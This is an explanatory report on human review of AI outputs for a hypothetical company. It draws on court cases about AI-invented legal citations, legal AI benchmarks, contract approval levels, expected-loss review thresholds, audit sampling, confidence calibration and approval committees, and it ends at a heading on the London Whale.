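The leading English ruling, Ayinde (2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a housing claim against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to find them, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or included the fakes deliberately. In the other, an £89 million claim against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face proceedings for contempt of court. It also said that guidance on AI was not enough by itself and that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical steps to make lawyers follow it.

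Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database held 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

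The number of hallucination cases seems to have begun falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem overall. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the counts for recent quarters could still grow. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, up from 712 at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older cases apparently came to light later.

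The UK has far fewer known cases. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100, including suspected ones, by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). In one recent case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A policy that covers only the AI tools a firm has bought would not cover AI answers in search results.

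Penalties vary widely. In Charlotin's database entries for April and early May 2026, people without lawyers mostly received warnings, and fines for lawyers were often between $1,000 and $2,500. Alabama's supreme court imposed $17,200 on one lawyer. Georgia's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order because it also relied on invented cases. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to rule against his side and end the case. He then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them. In 2025 a federal judge in Alabama disqualified a lawyer from a case. For a company like Brackwell, losing its lawyer or its case would usually cost much more than the fine.

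### How the reviews failed

The law firm in Leiske v. Kidd, a 2026 dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, had better formal safeguards than most. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and that more than 200 employees had completed training. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments, assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the cases himself. The brief contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed decisions.

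The other side pointed out the errors five days later. The next day the firm filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) applied Delaware's Rule 11, which resembles the federal rule, and wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to make a reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. According to Brinsa, she later ordered the signer to pay $2,500 himself and spared the firm because of its policy and training. A written policy can therefore protect a firm from sanctions even when errors get through because a lawyer did not follow it.

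In Mata, the Qatar National Bank case and Leiske, the lawyer responsible for the filing had not read the decisions it cited. Each had relied on a colleague, a client, or a junior lawyer and a paralegal to read them. More signatures do not solve this problem. In a patent case, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed one side's filings had violated Rule 11. Time pressure makes the problem worse. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. He took responsibility for the errors, and the judge sanctioned only the other two lawyers.

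These cases are weak evidence of how often review works, because courts do not write decisions about fake citations that a lawyer removed before filing. They do suggest that a useful review would check both that each cited case exists and that it supports the argument. Free software can do the first check, but someone has to read the case to do the second. If a brief for Brackwell cites 30 cases and the relevant passage in each takes ten minutes to read, the reading takes five hours. The signer can share that work, but should at least see a record of who read which case and open the ones the argument depends on.

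A reviewer may miss what the AI has left out. Williams argues that reviewing a document cannot expose an omission, such as a binding precedent that the tool never found, because nothing in the text points to it. This is slightly too strong, since a lawyer who knows the field may notice that a familiar case is absent. But a lawyer working outside their specialty would probably have to redo some of the research to find such a gap.

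### How often legal AI tools are wrong

In July 2025 the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT and three specialised legal research products. Large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI, and at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing where it came from. Vals AI's report, *VLAIR*, based 50% of the overall score on accuracy, 40% on the sources cited and 10% on presentation.

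The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80% and the specialised products averaged the same. Answers could earn partial credit, so an average of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. Scores were 14 points lower on average when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

The test may slightly overstate AI's performance. Lawyers tend to write shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out something in the model answer. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Even so, if lawyers working alone do no better than the tool, a reviewer who corrects an AI answer from memory could easily make it worse. Reviewers add most by reading the sources and by knowing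 facts about the client that the tool lacks.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) combined two search methods with four language models to build eight systems that look up passages of law and write answers from them. They asked the systems 317 questions about the GDPR and a national civil code, split each answer into separate claims, and checked whether the evidence supported each one. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so current products may well do better.

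Checking is tedious even with the best system. Only 1.5% of the claims in its GDPR answers lacked support, but each answer contained about 18 claims, and one answer in five had at least one unsupported claim. A reviewer who checked five typical answers would have to check about 90 claims to find one or two unsupported ones. Das and colleagues also report how many claims the evidence directly contradicted, but some of those figures are higher than the totals that should include them, so they are hard to rely on. The systems were particularly error-prone when a question contained a false assumption. A lawyer who asks "Why is this clause void?" may get a convincing explanation even if the clause is valid.

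The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers tested products from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Specialised tools can still make errors, however. Charlotin's database includes an April 2026 case with seven invented citations and lists LexisNexis, a legal research service, as the tool.

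### Approval levels for contracts

Most of a company's legal work never reaches a court, and Rule 11 does not apply to its contracts. Legal departments usually decide who must approve a contract based on its value, the most the company could owe if something went wrong, any departure from its standard terms, and the governing law. The levels below are Brackwell's own choices. If the columns give different levels, the highest applies to the whole contract.

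| Who approves the terms | Total value | Liability cap | Departure from standard terms | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract manager | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 | None | Delaware or New York |
| In-house lawyer | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Alternative wording that the department has already approved | Another US state, or England |
| General counsel (the head of the legal department) | Up to $5 million | Up to $5 million | Anything else | Anywhere else |
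| Finance committee, advised by the general counsel | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | – | – |
| Board, advised by the general counsel | Any amount | Any amount, or no cap | – | – |

Suppose Brackwell agrees to maintain a German customer's machines for three years at $180,000 a year. Its AI system drafts the contract from Brackwell's standard form and adds the changes the customer has asked for. It records the value as $180,000 and describes the changes as minor, which would send the contract to the contract manager. The contract manager reads it and finds four things:

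- **Value.** The customer is committed for three years, so the contract is worth $540,000. An in-house lawyer must approve it.
- **Liability cap.** The customer wants a cap of $3 million, so the contract goes to the general counsel.
- **Standard terms.** The customer has deleted the clause under which Brackwell does not pay for lost profits. The department has no approved alternative, so this also goes to the general counsel.
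- **Governing law.** The customer wants German law, which again requires the general counsel.

The last point affects the liability cap because German courts often refuse to enforce limits on liability in a company's standard terms, even between businesses. If the cap failed, Brackwell's liability would be unlimited and the contract would have to go to the board. Few directors would want to spend time on a $540,000 maintenance contract, so the general counsel persuades the customer to accept English law and a cap of $1 million, and decides that Brackwell can accept liability for lost profits up to that amount. The general counsel still has to approve the contract because of the deleted clause. The business side separately needs approval for any money Brackwell will spend on the work.

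The AI misjudged the contract's value and the importance of the changes, so it would have sent the contract to someone without the authority to approve it. A system can suggest an approval level, but a person should confirm the facts that determine it, which takes a few minutes per contract. The general counsel should also approve every change to the standard form, because the AI will copy each change into every later draft.

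An AI system's searches of signed contracts are harder to review than its drafts of new ones. The legal team in COSO's termination-clause example sent low-confidence results to a person, but this helps only if the system reports low confidence when its results are unreliable. If the scanning software has lost a page, the system may report with high confidence that the contract has no termination clause.

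Suppose Brackwell searches 2,000 supplier contracts, and the system finds the clause in 500 of them. If lawyers check only those 500, they can remove false alarms but won't find any clauses the system missed, so they also need to sample the other 1,500, of which 200 are scans. If they read 100 of the scans and find the clause in ten, the system has probably missed about 20 in all, and they should read the remaining scans. If they read 100 of the 1,300 clean files and find nothing, the system could still have missed the clause in up to 3% of those files, or 39 contracts. That may be acceptable for a rough estimate of how many suppliers can walk away, but a lawyer should read any contract before Brackwell ends it.

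### Mazur and Garfield AI

English law reserves some legal work, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people. The Mazur case tested how much of that work they can delegate. Taylor Wessing's *who can do what in litigation* (2026) explains that a law firm was pursuing two former clients for unpaid fees, and someone without a practising certificate had signed the particulars of claim. In September 2025 the High Court held that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under supervision. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes how the ruling alarmed law firms, because their ordinary way of working might have been a crime.

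The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. Unauthorised staff may carry out these tasks if an authorised person keeps responsibility for them. The law then treats the authorised person as conducting the litigation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* notes that this requires proper direction, management, supervision and control. The court left the details to the regulators. Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* says poor supervision can still lead to criminal liability and advises firms to keep evidence of their supervision.

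The dispute was about a member of staff, but the reasoning seems to extend to AI. A solicitor who directs the software and controls what it files is conducting the litigation, much as if a trainee had drafted the papers. If the solicitor is in charge in name only, the firm may have nobody lawfully conducting the litigation.

In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system drafts reminder letters, claim forms and other documents. It needs the client's approval before taking each step, and it is not allowed to propose case law because the regulator considered the risk of invented citations too high. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces.

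The client's approval and the solicitor's accountability cover different errors. A plumber who is owed £2,000 can confirm the invoice, the amount and the customer's name, but probably cannot tell whether the interest rate in the claim is right. When the firm launched, its co-founder Philip Young, a solicitor, said he was checking every output and expected to move to checking samples as the business grew. Under Mazur, checking samples could be adequate supervision for simple claims that closely resemble one another. It would be harder to defend if the debtor disputed the debt, since a sample of routine claims gives little evidence of how well the system handles a contested one.

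## Setting the threshold for human approval

Brackwell has to choose the amount above which a person checks an entry before the AI system posts it. The usual method is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### The expected-loss rule

Let *p* be the probability that an entry is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong entry goes through. Let *d* be the catch rate, the share of wrong entries that a reviewer detects, and *c* the cost of reviewing one entry. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the company pays *c* and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is cheaper when

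*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose 0.5% of Brackwell's entries are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones, and each review takes half an hour of an accountant's time, which costs $40. Review is worth its cost when *L* is more than $40 ÷ (0.005 × 0.6), or about $13,300. Reviewing an average $2,000 entry would cost $40 and prevent an expected loss of $6. Reviewing all 8,000 small entries would cost $320,000 a month and prevent about $48,000 of losses. A later section covers how to measure the catch rate.

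A three-minute glance would cost only $4, but if it caught just 6% of errors, the threshold would be exactly the same. The result depends heavily on the other assumptions too:

| Assumption changed | New threshold |
|---|---|
| 2% of entries are wrong | $3,300 |
| Reviewers catch only 30% of errors | $26,700 |
| Brackwell later recovers 90% of each loss | $133,000 |
| Reviewers also spoil 0.1% of the correct entries | $20,000 |

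The loss from a mistake can differ from the amount of the entry. Brackwell may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier, but if it posts an expense to the wrong account and corrects it a week later, it loses little more than the time spent on the correction.

Under this rule, the threshold rises when reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, so a company with poor reviewers should review fewer decisions. The company would usually do better to improve its reviews. Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. It uses the error rate remaining after review, including any errors the reviewers introduce, and if that rate is high enough, no review is worth paying for.

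### From Chow's reject option to deferral

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out a similar rule for when a pattern-recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should decline to classify an item. Researchers call this the reject option, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version. In the simplest form of the rule, the system rejects an item when the probability of error exceeds the cost of rejecting it divided by the cost of an error. For a $13,300 entry and a $40 review, that threshold is 0.3%. Brackwell's rule gives 0.5% for the same entry because it allows for reviewers who miss 40% of errors.

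According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for different classes of item work better. Brackwell could set a threshold for each type of entry. If 0.1% of rent entries are wrong, their threshold would be $66,700, and if 2% of foreign-currency invoices are wrong, theirs would be $3,300.

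Researchers now study similar choices as "learning to defer", in which a system learns which cases to pass to a person or another model. The basic condition is much the same in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), where asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. A practical difficulty is paying for the data. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier work generally took the correct answers and the experts' costs as given. If Brackwell had accountants check 2,000 entries to estimate its error rate, they would find about ten errors at a cost of $80,000.

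The threshold should also take into account how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system that sends a language model's uncertain answers to a queue of human experts. Each deferred answer can delay others, so the best threshold changes with the length of the queue. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account reduced costs only when the experts couldn't keep up. The model assumes that experts are always right, which makes human review look better than it is.

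If delays at the end of the month doubled the effective cost of a review to $80, Brackwell's threshold would double to $26,700. This is risky for accounts, because it would loosen the check just before the figures become final, though it may be sensible for customer enquiries. Lonkar's approach is safer. A company first sets the highest error rate it will accept in critical items, such as amounts and plus or minus signs, and works out how much reviewing its staff can do. It then picks the cheapest threshold that stays within both limits. If no threshold does, the system is not ready to work without review.

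### How small errors add up

The expected-loss rule has a more serious weakness when the entries feed published accounts. Like the delegation of authority, it applies to one entry at a time. At an error rate of 0.5%, about 40 of Brackwell's 8,000 small entries are wrong each month, and those 40 total about $80,000.

A systematic error could be far larger. Suppose a software update makes Brackwell's system record all maintenance costs as assets, and these costs make up 30% of the $16 million that it posts in small entries each month. The accounts are then wrong by $4.8 million after one month. That exceeds performance materiality of $3.75 million and is close to overall materiality, but nobody reviews the entries because each is below $13,300.

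The average error rate can hide this risk. If the system made no other mistakes and had this fault for one month in five years, it would misstate $4.8 million out of $960 million. That is 0.5%, the same rate used to calculate the $13,300 threshold.

US government auditors make a much more cautious assumption about small items. GAO, the congressional audit office, publishes the *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) with federal inspectors general. Before finishing an audit under the manual, auditors estimate how far the accounts could be wrong. They count every amount they左left untested because it was individually immaterial, even a trivial one, as 100% overstated. They then add the uncorrected errors and an allowance for the imprecision of their tests. By this method, one month of unchecked small entries at Brackwell would count as a possible error of $16 million, more than three times overall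 materiality. The manual covers federal bodies and its estimate is deliberately conservative, but it gives good reason not to leave any large group of entries completely unchecked.

### Sampling below the threshold

A small random sample can reveal a large systematic error. If entries making up 30% of the total value are wrong, ten entries picked at random in proportion to their value will include at least one wrong entry 97% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would notice at least one error 86% of the time. Finding smaller errors takes a larger sample.

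Auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which treats every dollar, rather than every entry, as an item that the sample may pick. The US National Academies trace it to a procedure that an auditor named Stringer developed with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University. It gave auditors a way to draw a conclusion even when they found no errors in the sample. Brackwell can apply it as follows:

1. Spread performance materiality over the year. $3.75 million ÷ 12 gives a tolerable error of $312,500 a month.
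2. Calculate the sample size. For 95% confidence with no errors expected, it is about 3 × $16 million ÷ $312,500, or 154 entries.
3. Divide $16 million by 154 to get an interval of about $103,900.
4. Start at a random dollar within the first interval and select the entry that contains it, then the entry that contains every 103,900th dollar after that. A $10,000 entry is five times as likely to be selected as a $2,000 one.
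5. Check each selected entry against the invoice and other evidence.

The factor of 3 comes from the chance of missing every error. If $312,500 of the $16 million is wrong, a randomly chosen dollar has about a 98.05% chance of being correct. The probability that all 154 sampled dollars are correct is 0.9805 to the power of 154, or a little under 5%. If the reviewers find no errors, Brackwell can therefore be 95% confident that the month's overstatement is below $312,500. The firm Patron Accounting publishes the same formula with a factor of 1.61 for 80% confidence, which would reduce the sample to 83 entries.

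Checking 154 entries a month at $40 each costs about $6,200. Brackwell could spend much less if it only wanted a conclusion about the whole year, because annual small entries of $192 million and a tolerable error of $3.75 million also require 154 entries for the whole year, or about 13 a month. Checking 154 entries every month lets the team find a slow 2% error before it has run for most of the year.

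#### What the calculation assumes

Monetary-unit sampling is designed to find overstatements, and the National Academies note that the original method assumes no error is larger than the recorded amount. If the system records a $10,000 cost as $100, the entry has about one chance in a thousand of being selected. If it records nothing, the cost cannot be selected. Brackwell therefore needs a separate check that starts from supplier invoices and later payments and looks for the matching entries. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to audit software, says the method works best when fewer than about 5% of items are wrong and none has a value of zero.

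The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a larger sample reduces sampling risk, which is the risk that the sample differs from the whole. The PCAOB also warns of nonsampling risk, because an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a material error. If Brackwell's reviewers catch only 60% of the errors in the sample, they need 256 entries rather than 154 for the same confidence.

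#### When the sample contains an error

Auditors measure an error by its "tainting", which HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial* defines as the error's percentage of the recorded amount. If a selected entry is recorded as $2,000 but should be $1,500, the tainting is 25%. The entry represents an interval of $103,900, so the best estimate of the error in the month's entries is 25% of that, or about $26,000. The upper limit on the error at 95% confidence rises to about $357,000, above the tolerable $312,500. An entry that should not exist has a tainting of 100% and raises the limit to about $493,000.

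A single $500 mistake can invalidate the month's conclusion because Brackwell chose the smallest sample that would work if there were no errors. Auditors who expect some errors take a larger sample and can tolerate a few. In HighBond's example, the account counts as materially misstated only if the taintings add up to more than 219.48%.

GAO tells auditors not to assume that an error is isolated, which is particularly good advice when software prepared the entry. As well as correcting the $500 error, the accounting team should search for entries with the same supplier, document layout or account, and stop the system from posting similar ones until someone knows the cause. If the fault affects only one supplier, the team can correct all of that supplier's entries and test the rest again.

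### Triggers other than the amount

Some small entries still need human review, often because one of the numbers in the expected-loss rule is unusually high. If 10% of entries from a new supplier's invoices are wrong, the threshold for them is about $670. Brackwell won't know the error rate at first, so it makes sense to review the first few entries whatever their amount.

COSO describes a procurement team that used AI to extract discount terms from supplier contracts. When a supplier's new template contained unusual wording, the system recorded "no discount". The team began flagging new templates automatically and set aside a day each quarter to check the system's accuracy across all active suppliers. COSO also recommends that two people review a new template before the system processes it in normal operation.

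An action that is hard to reverse raises the loss, since money sent to a fraudster's bank account may be gone for good. A changed bank account therefore deserves a phone call to the supplier, on a number the company already had, however small the payment. (Regulators have suggested further triggers for AI agents, which a later section covers.)

Related parties are people or businesses with close ties to the company, such as a firm owned by a director's sister. A $3,000 payment to that firm can matter because of who receives it. The AI system won't recognise the connection unless Brackwell gives it an up-to-date list of related parties, so this trigger also depends on directors reporting their interests.

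Cumulative totals can expose problems that single entries don't. Brackwell can add up what it posts for each supplier over 30 days and compare each account's monthly total with what it expected. In the maintenance example, the expense account would be $4.8 million lower than usual and the asset account $4.8 million higher, which the controller could see without opening an entry. The factors GAO says auditors should consider also include errors that are immaterial now but build up over several periods.

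### Whether confidence scores match accuracy

The AI system can give every entry a confidence score, which makes low confidence a convenient trigger for human approval. The trigger works only if wrong entries tend to score lower than correct ones. If tests showed that 20% of low-scoring entries were wrong, their threshold would be only about $330.

That differs from calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right. It can achieve this by giving every answer a score equal to its average accuracy (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). If Brackwell's system scored every entry at 99.5%, the scores would be well calibrated but useless for deciding which entries to review.

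Language models are also often poorly calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34%, but they were right only about 10% of the time. A company that tests its system only on easy entries could therefore misjudge how reliable the confidence scores are on difficult ones.

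The best models in more recent tests do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four answers and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, but five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, so a company that picks a small model to save money on routine entries may also get less reliable confidence scores.

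Stated confidence seems to be least reliable in very small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold fairly accurate internal information about their own correctness, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Using that information requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

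The evidence closest to Brackwell's situation comes from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Singaporean bank OCBC. They had two models extract amounts, dates, names and other fields from invoices and advertising order forms, then measured what share of the fields a company could approve automatically while keeping errors among the approved fields to 10% or less. When approval relied on the models' stated confidence, the share was between 0.1% and 7.0%. Asking a model the same question five times and checking how often its answers matched was no better, because a model that misreads a field often gives the same wrong value every time.

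Adding outside checks raised the share to between 49% and 72%. These tested whether the text was legible, whether the value was where that field normally appears, whether its format was valid and whether a second model gave the same answer. But a 10% error rate is 20 times the rate assumed for Brackwell. With a 5% limit, the strictest Jin and colleagues tested, the share was between 28% and 68%. Their method is also weakest on unfamiliar layouts, which is another reason to send new templates to a person.

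A high confidence cut-off still lets some errors through. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined AI systems that grade other models' answers. Among judgments with at least 90% confidence, the JEV system was wrong 2.1% of the time on one test and 6.5% on another. Checking more examples before choosing the cut-off lowered both the risk and the share of judgments passed to a stronger model, which typically fell from 32% with 96 examples to 13% with 384.

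A rule for sending cases to people can also seem effective if one counts only the cases it sends. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent judged 60 possible fraud cases and got 21 wrong. The researchers tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent disagreed with a separate statistical model that had given a clear score. The rule sent only two cases. The agent was wrong in both, but the rule missed its other 19 errors. The researchers designed the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes, so it might do even worse on new cases.

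Brackwell should therefore test its system's scores on its own entries, choose a cut-off, and confirm the cut-off on a separate set of entries. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of the entries above the cut-off are wrong, accountants would have to check about 600 without finding an error. Lonkar calculates that for a limit of 0.1%, they would have to check about 2,995. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but errors in entries from the same supplier's template often are not, so accountants would probably have to check more. Lonkar also insists that a company should not relax the threshold after seeing errors in the final test.

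### Splitting and gradual loosening

Once people know where a threshold is, some will try to stay below it. Economists have measured this in public contracts, where a large cluster of values just under a limit suggests manipulation. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that allowed public bodies to preselect contractors for contracts below new limits. Contracts then bunched just below those limits, mainly in construction and services. In the working-paper version, they report that the manipulation tripled the probability that an anonymous firm would win a contract just below the limit.

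Stricter scrutiny can do harm. Carril (2021), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, also found substantial bunching in US federal contracts, but the contracts that faced more scrutiny performed worse afterwards, and the rules discouraged some purchases. Procurement rules involve much more than a second person checking an entry, so the result may not carry over to accounting, but it suggests that Brackwell should not assume a lower threshold is always better.

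Staff can get under a limit by understating the amount or by dividing one purchase into several. An AI system may split a purchase without anyone intending it. If Brackwell's system posts a three-line, $30,000 invoice as three $10,000 entries, none reaches the $13,300 threshold. The company should apply the threshold to the whole invoice and add up related invoices from the same supplier. It can also check whether entries bunch just below the threshold. If 90 entries in a quarter fall between $12,300 and $13,300 but only 15 fall between $13,300 and $14,300, someone should find out why. Reviewing a random sample of smaller entries also helps, because nobody can then be sure that a small entry will escape review.

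Thresholds also tend to loosen over time. COSO describes a shared services centre where a wrong currency setting caused the AI system to flag many valid matches as exceptions, delaying the month-end close by two days. The centre fixed the cause by adding an automatic check of currency rates every morning. A team under pressure to close the books might have loosened the matching threshold instead and never restored it. If Brackwell raised its threshold by 10% a month to shorten the queue, the $13,300 would become about $41,700 within a year, though no single increase would look large.

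Loosening the threshold can also seem justified because it reduces the evidence of errors. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues studied, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer to an expert. If its estimate is too optimistic, it accepts more answers and gets less of the information that would correct the estimate. Brackwell would have the same problem if it judged its system by the number of errors reviewers report, because that number falls when they review fewer entries. The monthly sample avoids this because it includes entries that the system posted by itself.

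In COSO's auto-posting example, an AI system that reconciles records may post an item by itself only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the item breaks no company policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. Changing the threshold requires several approvers. COSO also suggests locking the settings, keeping a register of thresholds and periodically redoing some reconciliations by hand. With a register, Brackwell's approvers could compare a proposed threshold with the original $13,300 as well as with last month's figure.

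### Brackwell's thresholds

The expected-loss rule also covers outputs that could be wrong by $250,000 to $3.75 million, which Brackwell's materiality questions left undecided. Even at $250,000, a review prevents an expected loss of $750, so a person should review every output in this range.

The table collects the thresholds for money and accounts. The legal department's approval levels still apply to contract terms. Brackwell chose the figures itself, and if several rows apply, it follows all of them.

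| Output or event | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Routine entry to which no other row applies | Up to $13,300 | The system posts it, and the accounting team samples 154 of these entries a month |
| Larger entry | Over $13,300 | The accounting manager approves up to $50,000, the controller up to $1 million, the finance committee up to $10 million, and the board anything above that |
| Entry with a low confidence score | Over $330 | An accountant reviews it before the system posts it |
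| New supplier, template or type of transaction | First 20 entries, any amount | Two accountants review the template, and one reviews each entry |
| Total for one supplier over 30 days | Over $50,000, unless an approved contract covers it | The controller reviews the entries as one transaction |
| Monthly total of an account | More than $312,500 from the expected figure | The controller investigates before the books close |
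| Payment to a new or changed bank account | Any amount | The accounting manager confirms the account by phone before payment |
| Other action that is hard to reverse | Over $250,000 | The controller, or a higher body if the amount requires it, approves it first |
| Transaction with a related party | Any amount | The controller approves it, or the board if it is a loan to a director |
| Decision about an individual, such as a loan refusal | Any amount | A loan officer with the power to change it decides |
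| Output that could affect whether Brackwell meets a forecast, loan covenant, bonus target or regulation | Any amount | The controller reviews it |
| Estimate | Possible error over $250,000 | The controller reviews it, and the finance committee also approves it if the possible error exceeds $3.75 million |
| Accrual or disclosure of a legal claim | Possible loss over $3.75 million, or a disclosure threshold in Item 103 | The general counsel and the controller review it, and the finance committee approves it |
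| Error in the monthly sample | Any amount | The controller stops automatic posting of similar entries until the team finds the cause |
| Change to a threshold, confidence cut-off or sample size | Any change | The controller and a risk manager both approve it, and neither can configure the system |

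## Approval committees: members, powers and voting rules

Brackwell's thresholds send its largest AI outputs to the finance committee. A committee usually knows more than any one manager, so requiring three signatures can be much safer than requiring one. But the extra signatures may add little protection if the members all read the same misleading summary, or if each assumes that someone else has checked the figures.

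### Committees for uses and committees for outputs

Large companies, and banks in particular, already have several committees that deal with material figures and decisions. Their names and powers vary, but this is the usual division of work:

| Committee | What it approves | Level of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reports and announcements to investors | Single outputs |
| Credit | Loans too large for one officer to approve | Single outputs, and sometimes lending policy |
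| Valuation | Values of assets that have no reliable market price | Single outputs, and the methods behind them |
| Model risk | New models and major changes to existing ones | Models |
| AI | High-impact uses of AI | Uses |

Disclosure committees grew out of the officers' certifications under sections 302 and 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Daily Journal's *Disclosure committees a key component of good disclosure* explains. The SEC recommended them in 2002 but did not require them. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, surveys show that most companies have one. The SEC suggested members such as the controller, the general counsel, the risk management officer and the head of investor relations. The committees review filings, watch for events the company should disclose and help judge what is material.

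The AI committee is newer. COSO recommends one that meets regularly, and wants oversight bodies to be able to challenge assumptions, ask for independent validation and order corrections. In COSO's example, mentioned earlier, the committee sets the company's AI strategy, reviews risk assessments and approves high-impact uses. The example does not name finance among the committee's members, which is odd in guidance on internal control, although a company could count finance under business operations. The example also gives the committee no role in approving individual outputs.

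That gap is harmless if everyone knows about it. Suppose Brackwell's AI committee approves the loan-loss model in January, after tests show that it predicts defaults well overall. In April the model produces its $18 million allowance, and the paper for the finance committee describes the figure as the output of an approved model. The members may think that someone has approved the figure, when nobody has. The AI committee never saw it, and the model could have done well in the tests overall even if it underestimated defaults by farmers.

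Managers may just as easily mistake the finance committee's quarterly approval of the allowance for approval of the model, and then nobody retests the model after a software update. No second committee reviews small journal entries. One approval in January covers 96,000 entries by December, and only the monthly sample and the account totals show whether the system still works.

Brackwell can avoid much of this by having each committee write down the limits of its approval. For the loan model, the AI committee might record in its minutes that it has approved version 4 for business loans until the end of the year, that it has not approved any allowance, and that the finance committee must approve each allowance.

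### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had both levels of approval in 2012, when it lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. The losses came from a London portfolio that was supposed to offset part of the risk in the bank's lending. The portfolio was run by the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested some $350 billion of surplus deposits. Its positions were so large that the press called the senior trader the London Whale. The case did not involve AI, but the bank approved a faulty model and then faulty figures.

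#### The risk model

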